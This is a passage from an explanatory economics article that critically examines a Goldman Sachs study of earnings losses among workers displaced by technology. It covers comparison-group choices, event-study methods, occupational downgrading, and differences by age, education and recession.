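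The same bad luck would probably reduce the later earnings of people who lost jobs in those occupations. Comparing their earnings with those of other displaced workers would then mean attributing the whole difference to technology. Requiring a high routine score does not remove this problem, because bad luck affects some routine occupations too.

Ranking by decline also leaves out occupations that took up a new technology without shrinking. Bank tellers are the best-known example. The economist James Bessen showed that the number of US tellers did not fall as cash machines spread from the 1980s to the 2000s. Each branch needed fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. A ranking by decline over the two decades after 1985 would have left tellers out, even though someone choosing disrupted occupations in 1985 might well have included them.

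Edin, Evans and colleagues (2018), in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, used Swedish records to measure only declines that people could not have anticipated. This addresses a different problem with hindsight, which is that workers with good alternatives may leave early if they can see that an occupation is declining, and those who remain would have earned less anyway. Comparing workers with very similar starting characteristics, Edin and colleagues found that those in declining occupations lost about 2% to 5% of average cumulative earnings between 1986 and 2013. Losses were considerably larger for people who had started near the bottom of their occupation's pay range. These figures include people who kept their jobs, so they are likely to be smaller than the losses among displaced workers alone.

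Hindsight matters most when people use Goldman's results to predict the effects of AI. An AI exposure index identifies jobs before anyone knows which will shrink. Some may decline as typing did, while others may hold up as bank telling did in the 1990s. Mei and Rindels measured the cost of losing a job in occupations that had already declined, so applying their 5-point gap to every AI-exposed job would probably overstate the harm.

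## How earnings were compared with those of other job losers

In the ten years after a job loss, the real earnings of technology-displaced workers grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of never-displaced workers and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers, according to Goldman's note, as quoted by Lichtenberg. This suggests that about half of the larger gap is common to anyone who loses a job, and that the other half is associated with losing it in a shrinking occupation.

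This subtraction works only if both gaps were calculated the same way. If Goldman adjusted only one of them for age or education, the difference between them would have no clear meaning.

Sor describes the other displaced workers as people who lost their jobs "for other reasons", but the two groups are defined only by occupation, regardless of why the workers were laid off.

### The standard equation

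Economists usually make this kind of comparison with an event study, a regression that lines up workers' earnings by years since they lost a job. None of the press accounts includes Goldman's equation or lists the characteristics it adjusted for, and Goldman may simply have compared averages.

Krolikowski (2017), in *Choosing a Control Group for Displaced Workers*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, sets out the equation that most such studies use in some form. A simplified version, with an extra term to separate the two groups of job losers, is

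$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + X_{it}\beta + \sum_k \theta_k D^k_{it} + \sum_k \delta_k \,(T_i \times D^k_{it}) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $y_{it}$ | Real earnings of person $i$ in year $t$ |
| $\alpha_i$ | Person effect: whatever raises or lowers this person's earnings by the same amount every year |
| $\gamma_t$ | Year effect: whatever changes everyone's earnings in that year, such as a recession |
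| $X_{it}\beta$ | Effect of characteristics that change over time, such as age |
| $D^k_{it}$ | 1 if the person lost a job $k$ years before year $t$, otherwise 0 |
| $\theta_k$ | Gap between other displaced workers and never-displaced workers, $k$ years after the job loss |
| $T_i$ | 1 for a technology-displaced worker, otherwise 0 |
| $\delta_k$ | Additional gap for technology-displaced workers |
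| $\varepsilon_{it}$ | Whatever the other terms leave unexplained |

The typist from the earlier example lost her job at an insurance company in January 1990. In 1999 she is nine years past the job loss, so $D^9$ is 1 for her and every other $D$ is 0. Her earnings that year are the sum of her person effect, the effects of the year and her age, $\theta_9$, $\delta_9$ and chance. For a never-displaced worker every $D$ is 0 in every year, so these workers help to estimate the year and age effects, from which the equation estimates what the typist would have earned if she had kept her job. If $y$ is growth in earnings since before the job loss, Goldman's results correspond to $\theta_{10}$ and $\delta_{10}$ of about −5 points each.

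The person effect matters because displaced workers tend to earn less even before they lose their jobs. *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (Caetano, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) used the older of Goldman's two surveys to compare 748 people who lost a job between 1994 and 2002 with 2,483 who did not. In 1992, before any of these job losses, the first group typically earned about 16% less than the second. By 2002, they earned about 20% less. Comparing only their 2002 earnings would overstate the effect of job loss, because most of the gap already existed in 1992.

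A simple comparison of averages is also difficult because never-displaced workers have no job loss from which to start counting ten years. Pay usually rises faster at 25 than at 45, so if Goldman started counting at younger ages for never-displaced workers, their pay growth would look too high. The age and year effects in the equation adjust for this. Matching is an alternative. *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (2023), for example, pairs each displaced worker with three similar workers who kept their jobs, so that all four start from the same date.

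Adjusting for more characteristics does not always make a comparison fairer. Suppose the typist becomes a hotel receptionist. If the equation adjusts for current occupation, it compares her with other receptionists and misses any pay she lost by changing occupations. The usual solution is to leave occupation out, but Caetano and colleagues argue that this can mislead too, because pay grows at different rates in different occupations. They estimated how well paid each displaced worker's occupation would have been without the job loss, and adjusted for that. Their estimates of the earnings loss were about 30% smaller than those from either adjusting for current occupation or ignoring occupation.

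Goldman also could not have adjusted fully for workers' occupations before they lost their jobs. Within any one decade, that occupation determines whether a displaced worker counts as technology-displaced, so a full adjustment would leave no difference between the two groups to measure. At most, it could have adjusted for some features of the occupation, such as its typical wage.

The result also depends on how a study treats people with no earnings. Krolikowski included them, and they made up about 8.5% of the sample in 1980. Caetano and colleagues included only people with earnings in every survey year they used. Suppose that ten years after losing their jobs, 95 of every 100 technology-displaced workers earn 10% more than before and the other five earn nothing. Average growth is 10% among those with earnings but 4.5% across all 100. The press accounts don't make clear whether Goldman's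 average included people with no earnings.

### The gaps in dollars

The press accounts report the gaps between the groups but not how fast any group's earnings grew. This illustration assumes that everyone starts on $50,000 and that earnings grow over ten years, at constant prices, by 20% for never-displaced workers, 15% for other displaced workers and 10% for technology-displaced workers.

| Group | Growth over ten years | Earnings after ten years | Shortfall against never-displaced workers |
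|---|---|---|---|
| Never-displaced workers | 20% | $60,000 | None |
| Other displaced workers | 15% | $57,500 | 4.2% |
| Technology-displaced workers | 10% | $55,000 | 8.3% |

In this example, ten percentage points of growth equal a tenth of the starting salary, or $5,000. That is 8.3% of the $60,000 the never-displaced worker now earns, so the gap in salary is smaller than the 10 points that Wallace reports.

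Slower earnings growth does not necessarily mean a pay cut, although Sor refers to pay cuts that "lasted for a while". In the example, the technology-displaced worker ends the decade earning $5,000 more than the old salary. Without the missing growth rates, readers cannot tell whether the workers in Goldman's study also ended up earning more than before. If the earnings of never-displaced workers had grown by only 5%, growth 10 percentage points lower would mean a real fall of 5%.

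The 8.3% also depends on the assumed growth rates. If never-displaced workers' earnings had grown by 40%, the same 10 points would mean a salary 7.1% lower, and if their earnings had not grown at all, the salary would be 10% lower. Economists often run these regressions on the logarithm of earnings, where a coefficient of −0.10 means earnings are 9.5% lower whatever the growth rate. If Goldman converted such a coefficient into percentage points, Wallace's figure would be nearly right for salaries, provided that the groups started on equal pay.

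Workers with the same earnings gap after ten years can have lost different amounts in total. If the technology-displaced worker in the example falls behind by another $500 each year, the gap reaches $5,000 in year ten and the losses total $27,500. If the whole $5,000 gap opens in the first year and stays there, the losses total $50,000.

### Where the ten years start

The quoted sentence refers to the ten years "following a job loss", which most naturally means growth since the old job. But HR Grapevine's *'FOBO'* (2026) reports that workers displaced by technology also took a pay cut of more than 3% when they found new work, and readers need to know whether the ten-year figure includes that cut.

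Earnings growth measured from the old salary includes any pay cut on re-employment. If a technology-displaced worker goes from $50,000 to $48,500 in a new job and later reaches $55,000, their earnings have grown 10% from the old salary but 13.4% from the new one.

If growth is counted from re-employment, the initial pay cut adds to the loss from slower growth. Growth of 10% from $48,500 gives $53,350, which is 11.1% less than the never-displaced worker earns. This starting point also raises the shortfall against other displaced workers, who took almost no pay cut, by about two-thirds, from $2,500 to $4,150.

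Measuring earnings growth from the calendar year of the job loss would be misleading. A typist on $50,000 a year who is out of work for 20 weeks earns about $30,800 that year. If she earned $55,000 ten years later, her earnings would appear to have grown by 79%, mostly because she had gone back to working a full year.

### Never-displaced workers and later luck

Never-displaced workers are those with no layoff anywhere in the record, including the years after the comparison begins. If two typists have the same prospects in 1990 and both keep their jobs that year, but one is laid off in 1995, the group excludes her and her lower earnings. The remaining workers are partly selected for having done well in later years, so their earnings overstate what a displaced worker would have earned without the layoff.

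Krolikowski shows the problem with a simulation in which job loss does no lasting harm. Every worker earns 10 per period while employed. In each period, a worker has a 15% chance of losing the job, goes without pay for that period, and then finds work at the same wage. People who have lost a job still appear to earn an average of 1.5 less than never-displaced workers in every later period, because they continue to face the 15% risk while the comparison group includes only people who never lost a job.

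Krolikowski then compared the two methods using data on 10,830 heads of household from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, another long-running American survey, covering 1968 to 2009. About 40% of them lost a job at least once. Ten years after displacement, these workers were earning about 25% less than workers who had never been displaced. The loss was under 5%, and statistically indistinguishable from zero, when the comparison group was everyone who had kept their job in the year of the displacement, including those who lost one later.

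The second method, by contrast, can understate the loss. In the first couple of years after a first displacement, the annual risk of another was above 10%, compared with an average of 4.5% across the sample. If the first job loss causes some of the later ones, the earnings lost to those should count as part of its effect, but the second method treats each job loss as a separate event. Krolikowski estimated that even if the first job loss caused all of the extra risk, the average earnings loss after ten years would be about 9%. The true figure probably lies between the second method's estimate and 9%, far below 25%.

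These percentages can't be applied directly to Goldman's younger workers, but they give a rough idea of how much the gaps might change. If the same proportions held, the 5-point gap between other displaced and never-displaced workers would shrink to between 1 and 2 points, and the 10-point gap for technology-displaced workers would shrink to between 6 and 7. The gap between the two groups of displaced workers would still be 5 points, because that comparison doesn't use never-displaced workers. The objection therefore undermines the claim that half the cost is common to any job loss, but it doesn't affect the evidence that technology-displaced workers did worse than other job losers.

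Researchers must also choose which job loss to count from when someone has had several. Krolikowski found that counting from the most recent one produced apparent earnings gains of around 20% after ten years, because that method includes displaced workers only for years without another job loss. The press accounts don't report which loss Goldman counted from, or how it classified someone who lost one job in a stable occupation and another in a shrinking one.

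### Earnings before the job loss

A person effect removes a steady difference in pay between two workers, but not a difference in how fast their pay is growing. If displaced workers' pay was already growing more slowly, the estimated cost of losing the job will include some of that difference in growth.

Ishimaru (2026), in *Estimating Treatment Effects in Panel Data Without Parallel Trends*, used German social security records to compare two estimates of the earnings lost after displacement. The sample was West German men in their thirties who had vocational training and at least three years in their job. Those who lost their jobs between 2000 and 2004 had already been falling behind other men in earnings for years. A standard comparison put their loss nine years after displacement at 7,554 euros a year, or 27% of what they had earned before. A method that lets pay grow at different rates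 for different workers reduced the estimate to 4,221 euros, or 15%. Both calculations allowed the comparison group to include men who lost their jobs in later years, so leaving such men out cannot explain the difference.

Krolikowski's full equation includes a separate straight-line trend for each worker, a seemingly easier remedy. When Ishimaru tried this on the German data, the estimates implied that displaced workers were earning more eight or nine years later than if they had kept their jobs. Ishimaru thought this implausible and attributed it to the straight-line assumption.

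Earlier trends could also distort Goldman's comparison of its two groups of job losers. Employers may have been holding down typists' pay for years before they began cutting typing jobs. If, before the layoffs, the earnings of technology-displaced workers had been growing 0.3 points a year more slowly than those of other displaced workers, and would have continued to do so, that alone would account for about 3 of the 5 points. The press accounts mention no check for this. In the German study, more than half of the estimated loss remained after correcting for earlier trends, so such trends are a reason to expect a smaller gap but not to dismiss it.

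### Workers who kept their jobs in shrinking occupations

Falling demand for typists can also hold back the pay of those who never lose their jobs. The 5-point gap may therefore combine the extra cost of losing a job in a shrinking occupation with the cost of working in that occupation, which even those who keep their jobs can bear. Separating the two requires splitting the never-displaced workers by starting occupation, which creates a fourth group. All the growth rates in the table below are assumed, and those for displaced workers come from the earlier example.

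| Starting occupation | Growth for displaced workers | Growth for never-displaced workers | Cost of displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology-disrupted | 10% | 17% | 7 points |
| More stable | 15% | 20.5% | 5.5 points |
| Difference | 5 points | 3.5 points | 1.5 points |

Losing a job lowers earnings growth by 7 percentage points in the disrupted occupations and 5.5 points in the stable ones. The larger loss in disrupted occupations explains only 1.5 points of the 5-point gap in growth between displaced workers in the two groups. The remaining 3.5-point gap is also found among workers who kept their jobs. These figures are consistent with the 20% growth assumed earlier for all never-displaced workers if about one in seven of them started in a disrupted occupation.

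The split depends heavily on the 17% figure. If earnings had grown by 20.5% for people who kept their jobs in disrupted occupations, as they did for their counterparts elsewhere, all 5 points would be an extra cost of displacement. If their earnings had grown by 15.5%, none of it would be. Goldman doesn't report this group's results separately, so readers can't tell where the true figure falls between these cases.

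Edin and colleagues found that workers in declining Swedish occupations lost no more than 2% to 5% of their cumulative earnings, which suggests that the cost of being in such an occupation is real but moderate. In the example, workers who kept their jobs in disrupted occupations end the decade earning 2.9% less than those who kept theirs in stable ones, a loss of similar size. The two figures are only loosely comparable, since the Swedish one covers total earnings over a much longer period and includes people who lost their jobs.

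Comparing four groups would not remove all bias. When an insurer cuts its typing pool, it may keep the fastest typists, whose pay would have grown more than their colleagues' anyway. The 7-point cost of displacement would then be too high. Employers in stable occupations also choose whom to keep, so this would distort the 1.5-point figure only if employers were more selective in one kind of occupation than in the other.

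However the 5 points divide, they show how much worse technology-displaced workers did than other displaced workers, so the whole gap is useful for predicting which job losers will need the most help. The split matters more when deciding whether to prevent layoffs. In the example, keeping her job adds 7 points to a typist's earnings growth over the decade, but her pay still grows 3.5 points less than that of someone who kept a job in a stable occupation.

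## Job search, later occupations and household outcomes

In the note's short-run results, quoted by HR Grapevine, technology-displaced workers took about a month longer than other displaced workers to find a job. On re-employment, their real earnings were more than 3% lower than before, while the others had "negligible losses". Lichtenberg describes the losses as "more than 3% larger", which could also mean a loss of 10.3% against one of 10%. That reading is inconsistent with the note because other displaced workers lost almost nothing, so 3% is roughly both the loss for technology-displaced workers and the gap between the groups.

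### Search time and pay on re-employment

At first, the longer search costs more than the lower pay. For someone on $50,000 a year, an extra month without work costs about $4,200, while a 3% pay cut costs $1,500 a year. But the worker loses that month's pay only once, so if pay never caught up, the cut would cost more in total before the end of the third year.

Goldman's measure of search time could include every week between jobs or only the weeks spent looking for work. For the typist in the earlier example, the first method gives 20 weeks and the second 14. Lichtenberg reports the note's recession results in weeks of unemployment, so Mei and Rindels may have counted only the weeks spent searching.

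People who still had no job at their last interview are harder to include, because nobody knows how long their search will last. Leaving them out makes the average search look too short, especially in the group that had more trouble finding work. Economists can avoid this by estimating what share of the people still looking found a job in each week after the job loss.

Pay on re-employment has a similar problem because it leaves out anyone who never went back to work. Suppose each group has 100 people who all earned the same before losing their jobs. In the technology-displaced group, 90 find work at 3% less pay and ten never work again. In the other group, 95 find work at their old pay and five never work again. The pay gap among those who found work is 3%. If the people without jobs count as earning nothing, average earnings fall by 12.7% in the first group and 5% in the second, a gap of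 7.7 points.

The people who stay out of work may also be the ones with the worst offers. Someone whose only offer pays 30% less may retire instead, which makes the average pay cut among those who return look smaller. The 3% figure therefore probably understates the short-run harm, although it could overstate it if most people who stay out could have matched their old pay but can afford not to work.

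Recent Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show how much this could matter for older workers. Among people who lost a job between 2023 and 2025 after at least three years in it, 72.9% of those aged 25 to 54 were working again by January 2026, according to Lichtenberg, compared with 57.3% of those aged 55 to 64 and 38.6% of those 65 and older. Some had lost their jobs only weeks earlier, so more of them will return to work. Most of the job losses in Goldman's panels probably happened before workers turned 55, which limits the problem in its data.

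It is also unclear whether the 3% refers to hourly, weekly or annual earnings. It probably does not refer to earnings in the calendar year of the job loss, because an extra month without pay would alone reduce that year's total by about 8%. If it refers to weekly earnings, shorter hours could explain part of the loss.

### Further spells of unemployment

Sor reports that the risk of another spell of unemployment stayed higher for ten years after the job loss. This could mean that technology-displaced workers were more likely to become unemployed again in each of those years, or only that more of them did so at some point during the ten years.

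The second result could occur even if the extra risk were temporary. Suppose technology-displaced workers have a 15% chance of becoming unemployed in each of the first two years and an 8% chance each year after that, while other displaced workers have an 8% chance every year. By the end of year ten, about 63% of technology-displaced workers have been unemployed again, against 57% of the others, even though the extra risk ended eight years earlier. Policymakers deciding how long to support displaced workers would need the yearly figures.

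Repeated job losses can also hold down pay. A column on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, describes a "job ladder" in which new hires start on relatively low wages and move up as better offers arrive. Someone who loses a second job soon after the first has to start climbing again. The ladder doesn't explain why technology-displaced workers would face a higher risk of losing another job than other displaced workers, who also start near the bottom. One possible reason is that their new jobs are in occupations that employers are also automating.

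### Moving into more routine work

Goldman's economists found that technology-displaced workers were more likely to move into routine occupations that needed fewer analytical and interpersonal skills. They call this occupational downgrading. To measure it, a researcher subtracts the task scores of each worker's old occupation from those of the new one, then compares the average change among technology-displaced workers with the average among other displaced workers.

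A hypothetical bookkeeper at a furniture wholesaler keeps the ledgers, checks them against bank statements, sorts out discrepancies with suppliers and prepares monthly figures for the owner. In March 1998 the wholesaler installs accounting software that does most of this, and lays him off. Five months later he starts as a data-entry clerk at a health insurer, typing in claims. His pay, adjusted for inflation, falls from $15.00 an hour to $14.40, a cut of 4%.

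| Invented score | Bookkeeper | Data-entry clerk | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| Abstract tasks | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Manual tasks | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Index of routine task intensity | 0.4 | 1.4 | +1.0 |

His new job is more routine on every measure that changed. It may also be insecure, since 赵 lists both bookkeepers and data-entry workers among the 25 occupations in Goldman's October note.

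However, the finding could describe two different patterns. "Downgrading" implies that a worker's new job is more routine than the old one, as it is here. But technology-displaced workers could also end up in more routine jobs than other displaced workers simply because they started in more routine ones. If the bookkeeper had found another bookkeeping job and a laid-off manager another management job, the bookkeeper would still be doing more routine work than the manager, though neither had moved down.

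If Goldman did compare each worker's old and new jobs, the result is more striking than it sounds, because two things would make downgrading harder to find. Disrupted occupations tend to be near the routine end of the scale already, so most of the occupations a worker could move to are less routine. Random errors in occupation codes would also tend to make these workers appear to move towards less routine jobs.

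Some of these workers would have moved to a lower-ranked occupation anyway. Forsythe (2018) estimates that about 7% of employed Americans do so each year. The scores also don't capture changes within an occupation. If another firm had hired the bookkeeper under the same title but only had him type in invoices, his scores would not have changed.

### Why the new jobs paid less

Mei and Rindels suggest that the technology that eliminated these workers' jobs "likely" also made their skills less valuable. Carrington and Fallick (2015), in *Do We Know Why Earnings Fall with Job Displacement?*, doubt that displaced workers quickly lose general skills, such as knowing the rules of accounting. The bookkeeper in the example still knows how to keep a ledger, but other wholesalers can buy the same software, so fewer of them will pay for what he knows.

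Other explanations could also account for his pay cut, and each implies a different test.

| Explanation | How it applies to the bookkeeper | What a researcher should find if it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| His skills lost value | Software now does the work that earned him $15.00 an hour | Bookkeepers who already knew the new software lose less |
| He lost employer-specific pay | The wholesaler paid more than other firms for the same work | Bookkeepers who find another bookkeeping job still take a pay cut |
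| The local market was poor | Few firms in his town were hiring | People from other occupations who lost jobs in the town lose as much |
| He needed income urgently | His savings were running out, so he took the first offer | People with savings or a working partner lose less, and he moves back up later |

Other displaced workers can also lose employer-specific pay, live in towns with few jobs or run short of money. A cause can explain the 3% gap between the groups only if it affects technology-displaced workers more often or more severely.

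The evidence for the skills explanation is fairly strong. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, used online job adverts to measure how much each occupation's computer and software requirements grew between 2007 and 2017, then looked at the earnings of people who had lost jobs in those occupations. Workers from the occupations with the fastest-growing requirements lost the most, and technological change accounted for 45% of the average fall in earnings after job loss. The Stone Centre's summary of the study, *Technological change and the consequences of job loss*, adds that this result came mainly from workers who left the most exposed occupations. Braxton and Taska conclude that people without the new skills move to lower-paid occupations where their old skills are still useful.

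Their measure differs from Goldman's, because an occupation can demand more software skills without shrinking, but it tests the proposed cause more directly than a fall in employment does. Bana, an economist who studied vulnerable displaced workers, similarly concluded that the workers' difficulties had more to do with their skills than with what their former employers produced.

The economist Christopher Huckfeldt found that the cost of job loss fell almost entirely on people who changed occupation. Their initial earnings losses were more than double those of people who stayed in their occupation. This fits the skills explanation, but Huckfeldt offers another. In recessions employers become more selective, so unemployed people look for lower-skill jobs they have a better chance of getting. A worker can therefore end up in a lower-skill job even if technology has not made their skills less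 valuable.

Forsythe attributes about half of displaced workers' losses to differences in what firms pay, and suggests the rest could come from the weaker bargaining position of people who are out of work. Carrington and Fallick describe several reasons a long-serving worker can earn more than other firms would offer. One is that some employers hold down pay in the early years and make up for it later. In one example, pay rises from $10 to $20 an hour over ten years, so someone laid off near the end of that period loses most of the reward for having stayed.

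Kletzer and Fairlie point out that young workers are less likely to lose pay that depends on a union or a well-paying industry, and have less to lose when they leave a firm that promotes from within. Goldman's panels contained only fairly young workers in the 1980s and 1990s, so such employer-specific pay probably explains less of the loss in those decades than it would in the whole workforce.

New technology can also reduce employer-specific pay, which makes the two explanations harder to separate. *Training, technological changes, and displacement* uses American data from the 1990s to explain why many older workers lost their jobs to technological change. Their wages had risen steeply with their years of service, partly because they had skills useful only to their employer. When technology made those skills less valuable, keeping these workers at that pay was no longer profitable. They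 then lost more than other displaced workers.

Technology-displaced workers took a month longer to find a job, which is some evidence against urgent need as the main cause, since people who need money quickly would usually take a job sooner. But a long search can also create that need. American unemployment benefits typically last 26 weeks, so the bookkeeper's benefits had nearly run out when he took the data-entry job. A poor local job market could explain both the longer search and the lower pay. To rule that out, researchers would need to compare people who lost jobs in the same place at the same time.

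Carrington and Fallick conclude from their review that skills tied to a job or occupation are important, but other theories may be too.

Even if technology-displaced workers did move down more often, that may explain only part of their pay loss. Suppose that 30% of them move down, compared with 20% of other displaced workers. Suppose also that, in both groups, people who move down lose 12% of their pay and everyone else gains 3%. The average change is then zero for other displaced workers and −1.5% for technology-displaced workers. Moving down more often would then explain only half of a 3% gap. It would explain the whole gap only if 40% of technology-displaced workers moved down.

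This calculation also assumes that moving down caused the whole 15-point difference in pay between workers who did so and those who didn't. Some of the difference may have another cause, because workers whom employers consider weak candidates may get only poor offers for both routine and better jobs. Stronger evidence would come from an event that changed workers' options for reasons unrelated to their ability, such as a large company opening an accounts office near some laid-off bookkeepers but not others. The quoted passages describe downgrading as "a key mechanism" but give no estimate of how much of the pay loss it explains.

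### Wealth, home ownership and marriage

Goldman also studied the wealth and family lives of people displaced between the ages of 25 and 35. Lichtenberg reports that, compared with workers who were never displaced, they built up less wealth, largely because they bought homes later, and were less likely to be married at any given age. Wallace also mentions delays in forming households. None of the accounts includes the size of these differences.

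The marriage result uses never-displaced workers for comparison, so it cannot separate the effect of losing a job in a disrupted occupation from the effect of any layoff. Lichtenberg does not name a comparison group for wealth or home buying.

Poor health or an unsettled early career could make a person both more likely to lose a job and less likely to marry, so job loss may not cause any of the difference in marriage rates. The surveys began before most of these job losses, so a researcher can check whether the groups already differed. For example, if people who later lost their jobs were 5 percentage points less likely than others to be married at 24 and 8 points less likely at 35, a researcher making a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute only 3 points to the job loss.

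People can also be unmarried at a given age for different reasons. At 32, one person may have put off marriage from 30 to 33, while another may have divorced at 31 because of the strain of losing a job.

Buying a home later plausibly leaves people with less wealth, since homeowners build equity as they repay a mortgage and gain when prices rise. But the cost of waiting depends on the housing market. The younger cohort turned 25 between 2005 and 2009, so some who put off buying after a layoff would have avoided buying just before house prices crashed. Members of the older cohort who put off buying in the late 1990s missed several years of rising prices. An average across both cohorts could hide this difference.

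Marriage can affect wealth as well. If the study counted a couple's joint assets, people who married later would tend to have less wealth for that reason alone. A partner can also replace some of the lost income. Carrington and Fallick cite a study in which wives' extra earnings replaced 25% of their displaced husbands' lost income. A single worker who takes the same pay cut has no partner's earnings to rely on and may need longer to save for a home.

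## Differences by age, education, recession and retraining

The 10-point and 5-point gaps are averages across workers. Lichtenberg reports that in the ten years after a job loss, younger, college-educated and urban workers had roughly half the cumulative earnings losses of other workers displaced by technology. Workers who had held their jobs for less time also did better, though neither Lichtenberg nor Wallace says by how much.

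Half the loss can still be a large loss. If the two sets of workers were equal in number and the average shortfall against never-displaced workers was 10 points, their shortfalls would be about 6.7 and 13.3 points. (This treats "cumulative losses" as the shortfall in growth by year ten. The phrase could also mean total earnings lost over the decade.)

### Age, education, location and tenure

The press accounts don't make clear whether Mei and Rindels tested these traits separately or together. This matters because the traits overlap. Suppose that only education affects the losses, and that graduates lose 4 points of earnings growth while everyone else loses 12. If 60% of displaced workers in cities are graduates, compared with 20% elsewhere, city workers lose 7.2 points on average and the others lose 10.4. Living in a city would then appear to help, although it has no effect. To separate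 the effects, a researcher would put all the traits into one equation, which compares graduates in cities with graduates elsewhere, but the groups soon become very small.

Who most needs help depends partly on whether youth, a degree and living in a city each reduce the loss independently. If each halved it independently, an older worker in a small town without a degree would lose eight times as much as a young urban graduate. If all three reflected the same advantage, the ratio would be closer to two.

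Age and tenure are even harder to separate, because young workers can't have long tenure. The accounts also don't give the age cutoff Goldman used for younger workers. Given the ages the panels cover, most of the "older" workers were in mid-career, so the result provides little evidence about people who lose a job at 60.

Goldman attributes the advantage of these groups to flexibility. They changed occupation more readily and moved into jobs with more analytical work, which new technology made more productive instead of replacing. This is compatible with Huckfeldt's finding that the cost of job loss falls almost entirely on people who change occupation, if the direction of the move matters. A typist who becomes an office manager and one who becomes a hotel receptionist have both changed occupation. If most such moves are downward, people who change occupation will do badly on average.

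Mei attributes the difference by tenure to newer employees' skills being "less occupation-specific and therefore more transferable", in a passage Lichtenberg quotes from the October note. But the surveys record time with an employer, so a bookkeeper who changes firms every two years has short tenure even after 20 years of doing nothing but bookkeeping. Long-serving workers also have more employer-specific pay to lose, which would produce the same pattern even if everyone's skills were equally transferable. Comparing people with equal experience in an occupation but different tenure would help separate the two explanations.

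It is also unclear how much of the age gap is due to technology. Younger people may recover faster from any layoff, as Kletzer and Fairlie's results suggest. If young people who lost jobs in stable occupations also had half the losses of their older counterparts, the gap would not be specific to technology. Goldman's accounts compare younger technology-displaced workers with older ones, but don't report how either group fared relative to other displaced workers of the same age.

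The age result concerns recovery after a job loss. It is separate from the widening employment gap that *Highlights from the new revision of "Canaries in the Coal Mine?"* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found among young workers in AI-exposed occupations. The advantage of a degree may not carry over to job losses caused by AI, because graduates did well by moving into analytical work that earlier software could not do, and current AI can do much of that work. Goldman said in October that it was too early to assess differences by education and geography among people displaced from AI-exposed jobs.

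All four splits compare different groups of people. Graduates lost less, but sending a laid-off typist to college wouldn't necessarily halve her loss, because graduates differ from her in other ways. An employment office could still use the splits to decide whom to contact first, because it only needs to know who tends to do badly.

### Job losses in recessions

Lichtenberg reports that the gap between workers displaced by technology and other displaced workers was wider when the job loss came in a recession. The gap in time unemployed grew by about three weeks, and the gaps in the risk of becoming unemployed again and the risk of leaving the labour force (neither working nor looking for work) each grew by five percentage points.

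These figures are differences between gaps, as an example with invented search times shows.

| Weeks taken to find a job | Job lost in an expansion | Job lost in a recession |
|---|---|---|
| Other displaced workers | 20 | 30 |
| Technology-displaced workers | 23 | 36 |
| Gap | 3 | 6 |

A recession adds 13 weeks to a technology-displaced worker's job search, but ten of those weeks are common to everyone who loses a job in a recession, and only the other three correspond to Goldman's figure. If a third of the job losses happened in recessions, the average gap over the whole period would be four weeks, close to the one-month gap in the study.

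The two five-point figures should not be added together, because someone who becomes unemployed again in year two and gives up looking for work in year six counts towards both.

The data include few recessions, and the people in the panels were only certain ages in each one. The oldest were 25 in 1982, and in 2009 everyone was either 25 to 29 or 45 to 52. An apparent effect of recessions could therefore be partly due to age, or to something peculiar to one downturn, such as the housing crash that began before 2009.

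If the result holds, it is more useful for policy than the splits by age or education, because governments can change what they offer when unemployment rises. They could extend benefits or open more training places for people from shrinking occupations. The study does not show whether either measure would close the gap.

### Why employers automate in downturns

Part of the explanation may be that employers cut routine jobs in bursts. Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and it did not recover afterwards, according to Lichtenberg. Someone who loses a job to technology in a recession therefore competes for work with many people who have the same skills.

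The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu had earlier linked the loss of routine jobs to recessions in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020). In a jobless recovery, output rebounds after a recession but employment is slow to follow, as happened after the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09. Jaimovich and Siu found that essentially all the job losses in routine occupations occurred during downturns, and that the jobless recoveries could be accounted for by employment in those occupations failing to recover.

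A fall in routine jobs during a recession is weak evidence of automation, because many of these jobs are in factories, which lay people off in any recession when orders drop. The failure to rehire once orders return is stronger evidence that firms changed how they produce things, though they may have moved production abroad rather than automated it.

Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn looked for direct signs of such a change in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (2018). They used online job adverts to compare American cities that the 2007–09 recession hit hard with cities it hit less. Employers in the harder-hit cities raised their skill requirements more and had not lowered them by the end of 2015. They also invested more in equipment. A temporary surplus of applicants could explain the higher requirements in 2010, but it doesn't easily explain why they remained in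 2015, when unemployment had fallen a long way.

Firms wait for a recession to install software that would save money in a boom too, partly because reorganising work disrupts it, and disruption costs less when business is slow. Suppose a new ordering system would save a wholesaler $40,000 a year in clerks' pay, but installing it would cause weeks of confusion, costing $120,000 in lost profit when business is brisk and $20,000 when it is slow. If the owner expects a slump in two years, installing the system now would save $80,000 by then, leaving a net loss of $40,000, while waiting would cost only $20,000. In October 2025 Mei and another Goldman economist, David Mericle, cited a similar explanation, that "companies use recessions to restructure". They thought AI's full effect on employment might not appear until the next recession, Fortune (2025) reported.

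According to 赵, Briggs also estimated that a 1% technology-driven rise in productivity normally raises unemployment by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points at its peak, and by a further 0.1 to 0.2 points if unemployment is already rising. Unemployment rose by about five points in the 2007–09 recession. If the 25 disrupted occupations still lost an extra 4% of their jobs per point in a rise that large, they would lose an extra 20% or so in total, nearly as much as their average fall in employment.

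Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that new claims for unemployment benefit averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest on record. Goldman's economists expect layoffs to stay low for about another year, with larger effects from AI after that.

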